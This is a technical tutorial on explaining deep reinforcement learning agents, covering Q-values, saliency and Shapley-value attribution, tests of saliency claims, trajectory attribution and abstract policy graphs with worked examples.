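# Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Policy Summaries and Intended Outcomes

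## What an explanation of a learned agent has to answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward (a number, often zero) and arrives in a new state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action or estimates the values on which the choice is based. These agents have learned to play Atari games, Go and StarCraft II. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) also lists uses in robotics, communication networks and finance.

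Training leaves the developer with a large set of numerical weights that determine what the agent does in any state, but nobody can tell from them why it does it. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) note that the agent can choose an action in any state but provides neither a plan nor a set of rules, so the operator has to take its evaluation on trust. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to fill this gap. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to classify them. One reason is that "explain the agent" can mean several different requests.

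### The agent and its values

The usual mathematical model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A transition is one recorded step (state, action, reward, next state), and an episode is a run from a starting state to an end.

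The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. A deterministic policy names one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(a | s). Training searches for a policy that earns as much discounted reward as possible, where a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ times its face value. The Q-value of an action is the total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

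Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The state value V(s) is the same sum when the agent follows its policy from the first step, so V(s) = Q(s, π(s)) for a deterministic policy.

Some agents choose the action with the highest Q-value. Others train the policy itself and don't need Q-values to act. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls these agents policy-based. Many of them also train a value network alongside the policy to make learning less erratic, a design known as actor-critic.

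The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the standard example of an agent that acts on Q-values. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the network takes the last four screen images of a game as its state and outputs one Q-value for each possible action. Training begins with random weights. As the agent plays, it takes a random action with probability ε, so that it keeps exploring, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Over the first million frames, ε fell from 1 to 0.1. The training program stores every transition in a replay memory. After each step, it draws a random batch of stored transitions and computes a target for each, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action, or the reward alone if the episode ended there. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference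 between y and Q(s, a). Later versions compute the target with a separate copy of the network, the target network, which stabilises training.

Many small corrections of this sort carry reward back from the states where the agent collects it to the states that lead there. They carry it as a running total, and the procedure does not store which future states or separate rewards went into a Q-value.

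Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, show the loss with a drone in a small grid world. The drone can go down, where it picks up four coins worth 1 each, at steps 1 to 4. Or it can go up, where it finds nothing until step 4 and then a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95 the Q-values are:

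- down: 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 3.52
- up: 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26

So the drone moves down. Both routes hold 4 points, and their values differ only because of how long the drone has to wait for them. Someone who sees only 3.52 and 3.26 can't tell that, since a single reward of 3.71 at step 1 would also give 3.52. As Towers and colleagues point out, the expected rewards add up to the Q-value but can't be recovered from it.

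The 4 points also need checking, because training can change the rewards. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 during training so that the same training settings would suit games with very different scores. A drone trained this way would receive 1 for the chest, the same as for a coin, and going up would be worth 0.81. An explanation that cited the chest's 4 points would then describe a reward the agent never received.

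### Which question is it?

When the drone's owner asks why it went down, the question can mean several things, and a correct answer to one can be useless to someone who meant another. The owner may want to know which parts of the camera image affected the decision: the coins, the chest, or some patch of background that happened to accompany coins during training. Or they may want to know how the drone behaves in general, including on other maps, and whether it always takes the nearer reward. If they are asking what the drone expected to happen next, the answer is four coins in four steps. An owner who wanted the largest haul might ask what the drone is optimising, and learn that the discount factor makes it favour speed. An engineer will want to know how training produced the preference. Perhaps the drone hardly ever reached the chest, and its estimate of the value of going up is poor.

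Researchers have put more effort into explaining some aspects of agents than others. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys and sorted the methods by explanation target, the thing a method explains.

| Target | A question of this kind | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What is the agent's general way of deciding? | 192 |
| Single action | Why did the agent take this action at this step? | 105 |
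| Learning | Why did the policy develop into what it is? | 17 |
| Trajectory | Which steps of this episode were critical for its outcome? | 11 |
| Objective | What is the agent optimising? | 3 |

The counts depend on which works are included and how they are classified. Rachum and colleagues set aside work whose main purpose is to build trust, verify safety or summarise policies, and they grant that people can differ over which question a method mainly answers. A decision tree trained to imitate an agent, for example, lays out the whole policy and also gives a reason for each action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) puts such trees under "feature importance", with the heat maps, while Saulières puts them under policy. Saulières lists 54 works that train a readable policy from the start and 34 that fit a readable substitute to an opaque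 one, so a good part of the 192 is probably trees, rules and programs, and descriptions of what an agent tends to do over time are scarcer than that number suggests.

The table also lacks a row for what the agent expected to happen. Rachum and colleagues' distinction between the target of an explanation and its source, the information used to explain it, helps locate this gap. When the target is "Why this action?", a heat map over the input image explains the action using the present state, and a forecast of coming rewards explains it using the future. Both methods belong in the "single action" row.

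Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) addressed the second source in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. They observed that existing methods identify what in the current surroundings drives an agent to act but leave out what the agent expects the action to achieve. People seem to want the latter, since the paper cites an estimate by the psychologist Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations are about intent. "Expected" and "intended" are shorthand here for quantities that the agent learned, such as predicted visits to future states. Milani and colleagues put this work in a third category, among methods that explain an agent through its training or its MDP, so someone searching the surveys for expected outcomes will have to look in more than one place.

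Whatever the target, a why-question usually implies a comparison. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and what counts as an answer depends on the foil. An answer to "Why down and not up?" has to explain the timing of the rewards, while an answer to "Why down and not stay put?" only has to mention the coins. The foil can even be a whole policy. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a method that lets a user ask why the agent follows its learned policy and not another policy of interest, and answers with the expected consequences.

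### Recurring behaviour as a further target

Some faults fit none of the five rows. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender with access to millions of songs. It works well, except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of queries. Explaining a single choice wouldn't reveal the fault, because the song itself is fine, and in an explanation of the whole policy the fault would be hard to spot among everything else the recommender does.

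They propose making the behaviour itself a target. They define a behaviour as a pattern of actions that recurs across episodes, can be stronger or weaker, and concerns only certain states or kinds of action. The user specifies a behaviour by writing a behaviour measure, a function m: Π → ℝ that assigns a number to each policy in the set of possible policies Π. A larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly.

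Their examples compute m by averaging the policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of observations. For tailgating, the set contains situations in which the car is close behind another vehicle, and m is the average of 1 − π(slower | o), the probability that the car does anything other than slow down. m can also express a contrast. For the drone, m(π) = π(down | start) − π(up | start) measures how much more likely it is to go down than up. Because the observations are fixed, one can compute m without running the agent and differentiate it with respect to the network's weights. The question "Why does the car tailgate?" becomes "Why is m high?", which any gradient-based method can be used to study.

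Rachum and colleagues tried the definition in a simulated four-lane highway. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over four million steps. It then learned to speed up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. To define colliding as a behaviour, the researchers picked six situations in which moving left, moving right or accelerating led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the policy's probability of taking the action that led to the crash.

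They stopped at the measure and implemented no method to explain it. What they offer instead is an analysis of how three existing methods could take m in place of their usual targets:

- Data attribution would score each training record by whether it pushed m up or down, though only within the current round of training.
- SVERL-P shares out an agent's performance among its input features with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. It would share out m in the same way. The exact computation is practical only up to about 20 features.
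- COUNTERPOL would look for the smallest change to the policy that brings m to a chosen level.

The proposal requires the questioner to state the complaint precisely, but the resulting number is useful only if the formula captures that complaint, and the formulas are easy to get wrong. The tailgating measure gives its top score to a car that always changes lanes when a vehicle is close, because changing lanes also counts as not slowing down. Rachum and colleagues point out that a measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead will miss a policy that pulls out at 10 metres, and that a policy may produce arbitrary outputs in situations it never visits. A plain DQN also takes its top action with certainty, so every probability is 0 or 1 and the gradient of m is zero almost everywhere, unless someone first softens the choice into graded probabilities.

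### What a method needs

The field relies on two distinctions throughout, including in recent work such as *TREX* (2026), which covers agents with several objectives. A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global or policy-level explanation concerns the agent's behaviour across its states. A built-in (or "intrinsic") explanation comes from an agent that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is derived after training from an agent that is usually an opaque network.

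Several of the more interesting methods fall on both sides of these distinctions. Topin and Veloso build a global summary after training and then derive local explanations from it. Yau and colleagues explain individual decisions of an opaque agent, but their method needs records made during training because one Q-value can fit several different futures. Towers and colleagues retrain a finished agent to predict its rewards step by step. Their explanations therefore describe the retrained agent, which scores about as well as the original but may not make every decision the same way.

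For someone who has to produce an explanation, the labels matter less than access. The main requirements are these:

| What the method needs | What it opens up |
|---|---|
| The policy's response to any state the user supplies | Altering inputs to see which ones change the action; training a readable imitation |
| The network's weights | Heat maps from gradients; gradients of a behaviour measure |
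| A value function | Finding the states where the choice of action matters most; grouping states of similar value |
| Logged transitions | Mapping how the agent moves between groups of states |
| Features that mean something to people | Rules and groups that a person can read |
| A simulator | Rollouts, that is, fresh episodes from any starting point |
| Control over training | Splitting the reward into parts; recording expected future states; tracing the influence of training records |

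Topin and Veloso's method has moderate requirements. It takes the policy, a value function, a set of logged transitions and a description of each state in yes-or-no features, and it works with any training procedure that provides these. Several of the rival methods they discuss need a model of the environment, which may be more complicated than the policy. The value function is usually available after training, although an actor-critic agent can act without it and a supplier may not share it. The method discards every logged transition in which the finished policy would have acted differently, so a log from early in training may contain few usable transitions. Cheng and colleagues warn that methods that find an agent's critical states from stored episodes have limited ability to judge states missing from those episodes.

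A simulator removes that limit, but its rollouts show what happens when the agent acts, which can differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues list several reasons for this, including a mismatch between the training and test environments and systematic biases in the learning method. If the drone's chest disappeared after training, a rollout upwards would show an empty route, while the Q-value for "up" would still be 3.26. The rollout is better for predicting what will happen to the drone, but unsuited to finding out why the drone values that route so highly.

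Control over training is the hardest requirement to meet once an agent has been trained. Milani and colleagues note that the designer has to split the reward into meaningful parts before the agent starts learning. An auditor who receives a finished agent behind an interface can vary its inputs and train a model to imitate its outputs, and can watch it act if a simulator is available. But the auditor cannot recover a record of expected outcomes that was never kept, so a developer who expects to be asked for one has to plan for it before training starts.

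## Finding which inputs moved a decision, and what that leaves out

Attribution methods score how much each input feature affected a decision, either by changing part of the input and measuring how much the output changes, or by a related calculation. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores over it as a heat map, or saliency map. Most of these methods don't require retraining the agent.

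### Blurring part of the image

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, worked with actor-critic agents. For one frame I of a game, their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on I and record its logits u(I), the raw scores (one per action) that it converts into action probabilities.
2. Pick a pixel (i, j) and blur the area around it: I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M. Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out over several pixels, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.
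3. Run the network on I′ and compute the score S(i, j) = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖², which is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits.
4. Repeat for every fifth pixel in each direction, then stretch the grid of scores to the size of the frame.

The frames measured 80 by 80 pixels, so one map takes about 256 altered frames. Replacing the logits in step 3 with the state value gives a second map, which shows what affects the agent's estimate of how well it is doing. The method blurs part of the frame instead of covering it with a grey square because the square would add its own edges and colours, and the network might react to them. Blurring a ball leaves it in the picture but gives the network less information about its exact position.

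The best evidence for the method comes from a test in which the researchers planted a false cue. In each frame, they encoded a strong agent's preferred action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. One set of agents learned to imitate the strong agent from these frames, while control agents learned from frames with random hints. Both sets reached human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because blurring the hint pixels affected only the agents that relied on them.

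Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them. Even with maps, a quarter chose the agent that was using the hints. The hints were also easy to find, since they sat apart from the game and the researchers knew where they were.

The maps also helped uncover a fault nobody had planted. In Ms. Pac-Man, several half-trained agents responded to the maze corridors but hardly at all to the ghosts. Seeing this, the researchers checked the reward and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

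### Scoring only what bears on the chosen action

The blur score rises when any logit changes, including the logits of actions the agent didn't take. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods highlight it because removing it makes every white move worse. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the chosen move, so a method that measures change in the whole policy highlights that pawn as well.

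Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), corrects for both effects. It needs only the Q-values before and after a change from state s to s′. Let â be the action the agent chose. The first step is to turn the Q-values into shares and measure how much of its share the chosen action loses:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

This is the specificity term. If a change lowers all Q-values equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. For relevance, SARFA computes shares among the other actions only, before and after the change, and measures how far the two sets differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. It converts D to K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic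 mean of the two terms, which is low when either is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the chosen move has a Q-value of 2 and two alternatives have Q-values of 1 and −3. These figures are invented, but the three cases follow the chess example, in which a knight protects one of the pieces needed for the trap.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Fall in Q of chosen move | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
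| Queen | 0, −1, −5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, −3 | 2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues used the fall in Q alone, which gives the queen and the knight the same score. SARFA separates them, but it only reduces the pawn's score, which would have been 0.47 with K at 1. SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. Multiplying every Q-value by ten would change the scores but not the agent's choices, so maps from agents with different reward scales aren't directly comparable.

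Puri and colleagues gave forty club-level chess players fifteen puzzles, with or without a saliency map for the solution. Players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map and 72.4% with a SARFA map. They did worse than with no map when the maps came from Greydanus and colleagues' method (40.8%) or Iyer and colleagues' method (24.6%). The study tested whether a map helps people find a good move, so its results are only indirect evidence of how the engine found that move.

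Like other methods that score features by removing them, SARFA has some limits. It can't score an empty square, although an open line is often the point of a chess move. Removing a feature can also create a state that never occurs, such as Pong without a paddle. And because SARFA removes one feature at a time, it can miss redundant features. If either of two pieces is enough to guard a square, removing one changes little, so both get low scores.

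### Shapley values, and three things to explain

Shapley values deal with that last problem by considering every combination of features. Let F be the full set of a state's features, and v(C) the output when only the features in the subset C are known. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets C that leave out i. In words, reveal the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when i appears, and average over all possible orders. The scores always add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.

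Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a car that follows road signs through two junctions. At the first, the sign shows "right, 10 miles" and the car turns right. At the second, it shows "left, 2 miles" and the car turns left. The features are the direction and the distance. When a feature is unknown, the framework averages the car's behaviour over the states it normally visits that match what is known. Either feature alone identifies the first junction, so the probability of turning right is 1 with both features, 1 with either, and 0.5 with neither. The direction's score is therefore

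φ(direction) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

and the distance also gets 0.25.

Beechey and colleagues' main point is that v can stand for three different quantities: the agent's behaviour (the probability of an action), the outcome (the return it actually earns, meaning its total reward) and a prediction of that return. In the example each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the car can expect 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second. The two features happen to get equal scores throughout:

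| Junction | Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | Outcome: return earned | Prediction: return expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right, 10 miles) | +0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| Second (left, 2 miles) | +0.25 each | +2.5 each | +0.25 each |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the return, because both roads lead to the destination and are equally long. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map, with a return of −1. A car that couldn't see the sign would choose at random and average 4 points. The two features share the 5 points the sign is worth. The predictions start from 8.5, the average over both junctions. Seeing "10 miles" lowers the estimate, and "2 miles" raises it.

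Confusing these quantities leads to wrong explanations. Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to an agent's value function. The resulting scores explain a prediction, but readers could easily take them as reasons for the agent's actions. Beechey and colleagues give an example from noughts and crosses in which the agent must block a line or lose. Every game between two perfect players ends in a draw, so the predicted return is 0 in every state and every square gets a prediction score of 0. The outcome scores, however, are highest for the two opposing marks the agent has to block.

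The scores depend just as much on how unknown features are treated. Suppose the car reads only the direction and chooses at random when it can't see it. The direction then gets 0.5 and the distance 0. The framework's own averaging would still give 0.25 to each, because in the car's experience the direction can be inferred from the distance. An auditor looking for a spurious cue needs to know that, under this averaging, a cue that merely accompanies a genuine feature gets credit whether or not the network uses it. Filling in unknown features with independently drawn values gives unused features a score of 0, but it also gives the network signs the car has never seen, such as "left, 10 miles".

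Exact scores are practical only for small sets of features, so Beechey and colleagues outline a way to approximate them by sampling but haven't measured how well it works.

### Testing the claims people draw from saliency maps

A score for a patch of pixels becomes an explanation only when someone interprets it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about an agent, 46 claims in all. In every claim, researchers took a bright region to be something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

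They proposed writing each claim in a form that an experiment could refute: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which produces this behaviour. To test three such claims, they used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state the experimenter can edit directly. Moving a wall of bricks in ToyBox produces a valid game frame, whereas blurring produces an image the game could never produce. They ran each test with blur-based, object-based and gradient-based saliency maps.

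The first well-known claim was that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The map was bright around a tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness faded with shifts in one direction and grew with shifts in the other. When they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle, it did not reappear around the mirrored tunnel. The general claim that the agent aims at tunnels therefore failed, though the map may still have been accurate, since a network can respond to a tunnel on one side of the screen and ignore the same tunnel on the other.

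In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the score at intervals, randomising it, freezing it and making it count down. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between change in reward and change in brightness was between −0.10 and 0.29 across the three kinds of map, so brightness gave almost no indication of how badly the agent would do when the score changed. The maps had, however, correctly shown that the score mattered to the agent, although most people would have dismissed it as decoration.

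The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the maps as they approach, because the agent has learned to spot nearby threats. In ordinary play, the object-based maps showed no consistent relation between brightness and distance. In the blur-based maps, the two were modestly correlated (−0.19 to −0.32), although the paper counts this as no correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, the blur-based correlations shrank to 0.13 or less in magnitude. Distance itself had little effect, so something else that varied during play probably produced the earlier correlations.

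These experiments covered two games and one type of agent, which had no memory. But the recommendation to form hypotheses from saliency maps and then test them by changing the environment doesn't depend on the particular agents.

Later work has mostly supported that advice. Beechey and colleagues state that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms and that users must check what they infer from them. In their Minesweeper example, unopened squares that hid mines received negative outcome scores. A natural reading is that seeing such a square makes the agent more likely to open it, but the researchers had to compute a second set of scores to confirm this. They also report misreading a set of scores in their own earlier paper, where they swapped the contributions of two coordinates.

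The criticism has partial answers. A Shapley value has an exact definition, so two people can agree on what the number measures. Puri and colleagues tested whether SARFA's scores are stable by removing a random piece that experts had marked as unimportant from each of 100 chess puzzles. The scores matched the experts' choice of important pieces as well as before, at 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares the perturbation methods with one another.

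### Attributing decisions to past experience

A decision can also be attributed to the data the agent learned from. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) does this for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, or trajectories. The method converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, groups similar trajectories into clusters, and trains a new policy with one cluster left out. If the new policy chooses a different action in the state of interest, the omitted cluster is a candidate explanation for the original decision.

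Deshmukh and colleagues also asked people to pick the trajectories behind a decision in a simple grid task. People chose wrongly about 30% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the method is needed. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024) found partial support for the original paper's three technical claims but could not support its claim based on human subjects.

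*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to segments of trajectories, because a whole trajectory may contain several kinds of behaviour. *TREX* also uses segments, but for agents that balance several objectives. It records the trained agent at a chosen balance of objectives, cuts the recordings into 20-step pieces and clusters them. It then trains one policy on all the pieces and, for each cluster, another policy with that cluster left out.

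One of its tests used a simulated two-legged runner set to weight speed and energy saving equally. Leaving out one cluster raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy score by 15%. Video of that cluster showed short, slow hops, which is consistent with those changes. Leaving out a cluster of long strides had the opposite effect. When the runner was set to put speed first, leaving out any one cluster made little difference.

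The main drawback of *TREX* is that each cluster requires another round of training. It also compares imitations of the agent, and in the equal-weights test even the imitation trained on all the pieces scored about 10% below the original on speed. Because *TREX* starts from recordings of the finished agent, its clusters show which habits sustain a trade-off but not which early experiences created it.

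### Sequences of decisions

A feature score applies to one state, and often to one action in that state. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. Just before the shot, the saliency map was bright around the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even at the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this predictable opponent. They may well be right, but they got the series of moves from watching the game, because a single map can't show one. Atrey and colleagues list the conclusion among the untested claims.

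Adding up the scores doesn't recover the series either. Beechey and colleagues proved that a feature's behaviour scores average exactly zero when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. Each score measures a departure from the agent's average behaviour, and the departures cancel out. Their outcome scores need not cancel, but the researchers say it is unclear what the average would mean.

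The blur changes only the current frame, so it can also miss the influence of something that an agent with memory saw earlier. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory signal by 1% and found that this had the most effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They called the result preliminary, since any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

Even a score aimed at outcomes covers only features. Calculating the 2.5 points for the direction at the second junction requires working out that a wrong turn takes the car off the map, but the score doesn't include that fact. An attribution could likewise show that the coins in the picture raised the drone's Q-value for going down without telling its owner that the drone expected one coin at each of the next four steps. To describe what an agent does over time, an explanation has to include the states the agent passes through and their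 order. Topin and Veloso also measure feature importance, but they use it to group states, and their explanation shows how the agent moves between groups.

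## Building an abstract policy graph from a trained agent

An abstract policy graph is a flowchart of an agent's behaviour. Each node, or abstract state, is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action and, if the method works, behaves similarly afterwards. Each arrow shows the probability that the agent's next state falls in a particular group. The graph is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices, because the policy fixes the agent's action in each state. Topin and Veloso group states after training to describe one finished policy, whereas earlier researchers usually grouped them before or during training to make an MDP easier to learn.

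The APG Gen algorithm first sorts logged transitions into groups, then counts how often each group leads to each of the others.

### When two states belong together

Ideally, two states share a node if the agent would act alike from then on. For starting states s₁ and s₂, this means that

P(action a after t steps | start in s₁) ≈ P(action a after t steps | start in s₂)

for every action a and every number of steps t. Testing this directly would require averages over all the futures that could follow each state, which is often too expensive. Topin and Veloso compare state values instead. A state value already averages over the future, so the algorithm has no further averages to compute. Their reasoning is that two states with similar values lead to similar rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike. They note that another measure could take the place of the value. Several of the method's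 failures come from this substitution.

### Sorting the transitions

APG Gen sorts the logged transitions with the help of the policy, its value function and the yes-or-no (binary) features. It uses the features only for sorting, and the value network still receives its usual input. The steps are:

1. Discard every transition whose action differs from the one the finished policy would take in that state.
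2. Group the remaining transitions by action.
3. Within each group, compute the importance of every feature.
4. Find the largest importance in any group. If it exceeds a threshold ε, split that group in two, according to whether the feature is 0 or 1 in the starting state, and recompute the importances in both halves.
5. Repeat step 4 until no importance exceeds ε.

The importance comes from Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, usually shortened to FIRM. For each value a feature can take, FIRM averages the model's output over the data with that value. The feature's importance is the standard deviation of these averages. If the averages are all the same, knowing the feature tells you nothing about the average output, and its importance is 0. For a binary feature f, the formula reduces to

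I_f = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

In APG Gen, p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's transitions that start with the feature at 0 and at 1, and q₀ and q₁ are the average state values of those two sets. The sign of the feature's importance score shows whether the average value is higher with the feature at 1 or at 0, but the algorithm compares only the scores' magnitudes.

After a split, the chosen feature is constant within each half, so its importance there is 0 and the algorithm never splits that half on it again. An implementation needs to handle this case separately because the published pseudocode divides by both p₀ and p₁, one of which is zero for a constant feature.

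### Drawing the arrows

The probability on the arrow from group c to group d is the share of c's transitions whose next state lies in d. If 30 of a group's 40 transitions lead to d, the arrow's probability is 0.75. Transitions that end an episode lead to a terminal node, which has an arrow to itself so that the chain remains valid.

The algorithm finds a next state's group by looking the state up in a table of the starting states of all the transitions it kept. A state that appears in the log only as a destination is not in that table, but the policy's action in that state and the features used for the splits still determine its group.

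The running time grows linearly with the number of transitions and quadratically with the number of features. Computing all the importances for a group takes one pass through its transitions, with one operation per feature for each transition. Every split fixes one more feature, so with |F| features, each transition goes through at most about |F| passes and needs at most about |F|² operations. For 15 features and 16,384 transitions, that is about 3.7 million operations, which takes a computer very little time. A program can also store each state's value so the value network runs only once per transition.

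This bound is on the running time and gives little indication of the graph's size. In the worst case, 15 features could split the transitions for one action into 2¹⁵ groups, if there were enough transitions to fill them.

### A factory with four items

Topin and Veloso tested the method on PrereqWorld, a simplified production task they designed. The agent has to make one particular item, and most items require others as prerequisites. It can hold at most one of each item. Making an item uses up each of its prerequisites with probability 1 − ρ. Trying to make an item has no effect if the agent lacks a prerequisite or already has the item. The state has one binary feature per item, which is 1 if the agent has that item. The reward is −1 for every step that doesn't finish the task and 0 for the step that does, with no discounting.

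In their four-item example, ρ is 0 and the goal is item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 requires item 4. Item 2 also requires items 3 and 4 but is useless for the goal. An agent that starts with nothing has to make item 4, turn it into item 3, make another item 4 and then make item 1. The eight states in which the task is unfinished look like this:

| Items held | Best action | State value | Items held next |
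|---|---|---|---|
| none | make 4 | −3 | 4 |
| 4 | make 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | make 4 | −1 | 3, 4 |
| 3, 4 | make 1 | 0 | finished |
| 2 | make 4 | −3 | 2, 4 |
| 2, 4 | make 3 | −2 | 2, 3 |
| 2, 3 | make 4 | −1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | make 1 | 0 | finished |

Suppose the log contains each of these transitions once, plus one from early in training in which the agent held items 3 and 4 and made item 2. The finished policy would make item 1 in that state, so step 1 discards the early transition. Step 2 produces three groups, for "make 4", "make 3" and "make 1". In each of the "make 3" and "make 1" groups, all the states have the same value, so every importance is 0.

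The "make 4" group contains four states with values −3, −3, −1 and −1. Their average is −3 without item 3 and −1 with it, and each case makes up half the group:

I₃ = (−3 − (−1)) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −2 × 0.5 = −1

Its magnitude is 1. For item 2, the average is −2 with or without the item, so the importance is 0. Items 1 and 4 are absent from all four states and also score 0.

What happens next depends on ε. Topin and Veloso set it to the smallest difference in Q-value between the best and second-best action, which in PrereqWorld is 1. The algorithm splits a group only when an importance exceeds ε, and 1 does not exceed 1. The group stays whole, and the graph reads:

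- make 4 → make 3 (50%) or make 1 (50%)
- make 3 → make 4 (100%)
- make 1 → finished (100%)

This shows a coin-flip after "make 4", although neither the environment nor the policy involves any chance. With ε = 0.5, the algorithm splits the group on item 3, and every arrow has probability 1:

make 4 (without item 3) → make 3 → make 4 (with item 3) → make 1 → finished

This is the correct four-step plan, and it also shows that item 2 is irrelevant, since states with and without it share every node.

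### Choosing the threshold

The trouble at ε = 1 comes from how Topin and Veloso choose the threshold. They base it on interpreting a binary feature's importance as the expected change in value when the feature flips, but the formula multiplies the difference between the two average values by √(p₀p₁), which is never more than 0.5. In the example, having item 3 raises the average value by 2, but its importance is only 1. A threshold of ε can therefore hide differences of up to 2ε even when the feature is evenly split.

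A rare feature can have a much larger effect and still get a low importance score. If a warning light is on in 1% of a group's transitions, √(0.01 × 0.99) is about 0.1, so the light has to change the average value by about 10 before its importance reaches 1. A safety reviewer would want the graph to show a rare condition with serious consequences.

The importance also depends on how the log was collected. Suppose the log for the four-item factory came from complete episodes, with each of the eight starting states used equally often. Agents that start with nothing, or with only item 4, later pass through the state where they hold item 3 and need another item 4. Item 3 would then be present in three quarters of the "make 4" transitions, and its importance would drop to 2 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.87. At ε = 1, the graph would show a 25% chance of "make 3" and a 75% chance of "make 1". These probabilities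 describe the mix of states in the log, since an agent in any one of those states always does the same thing next.

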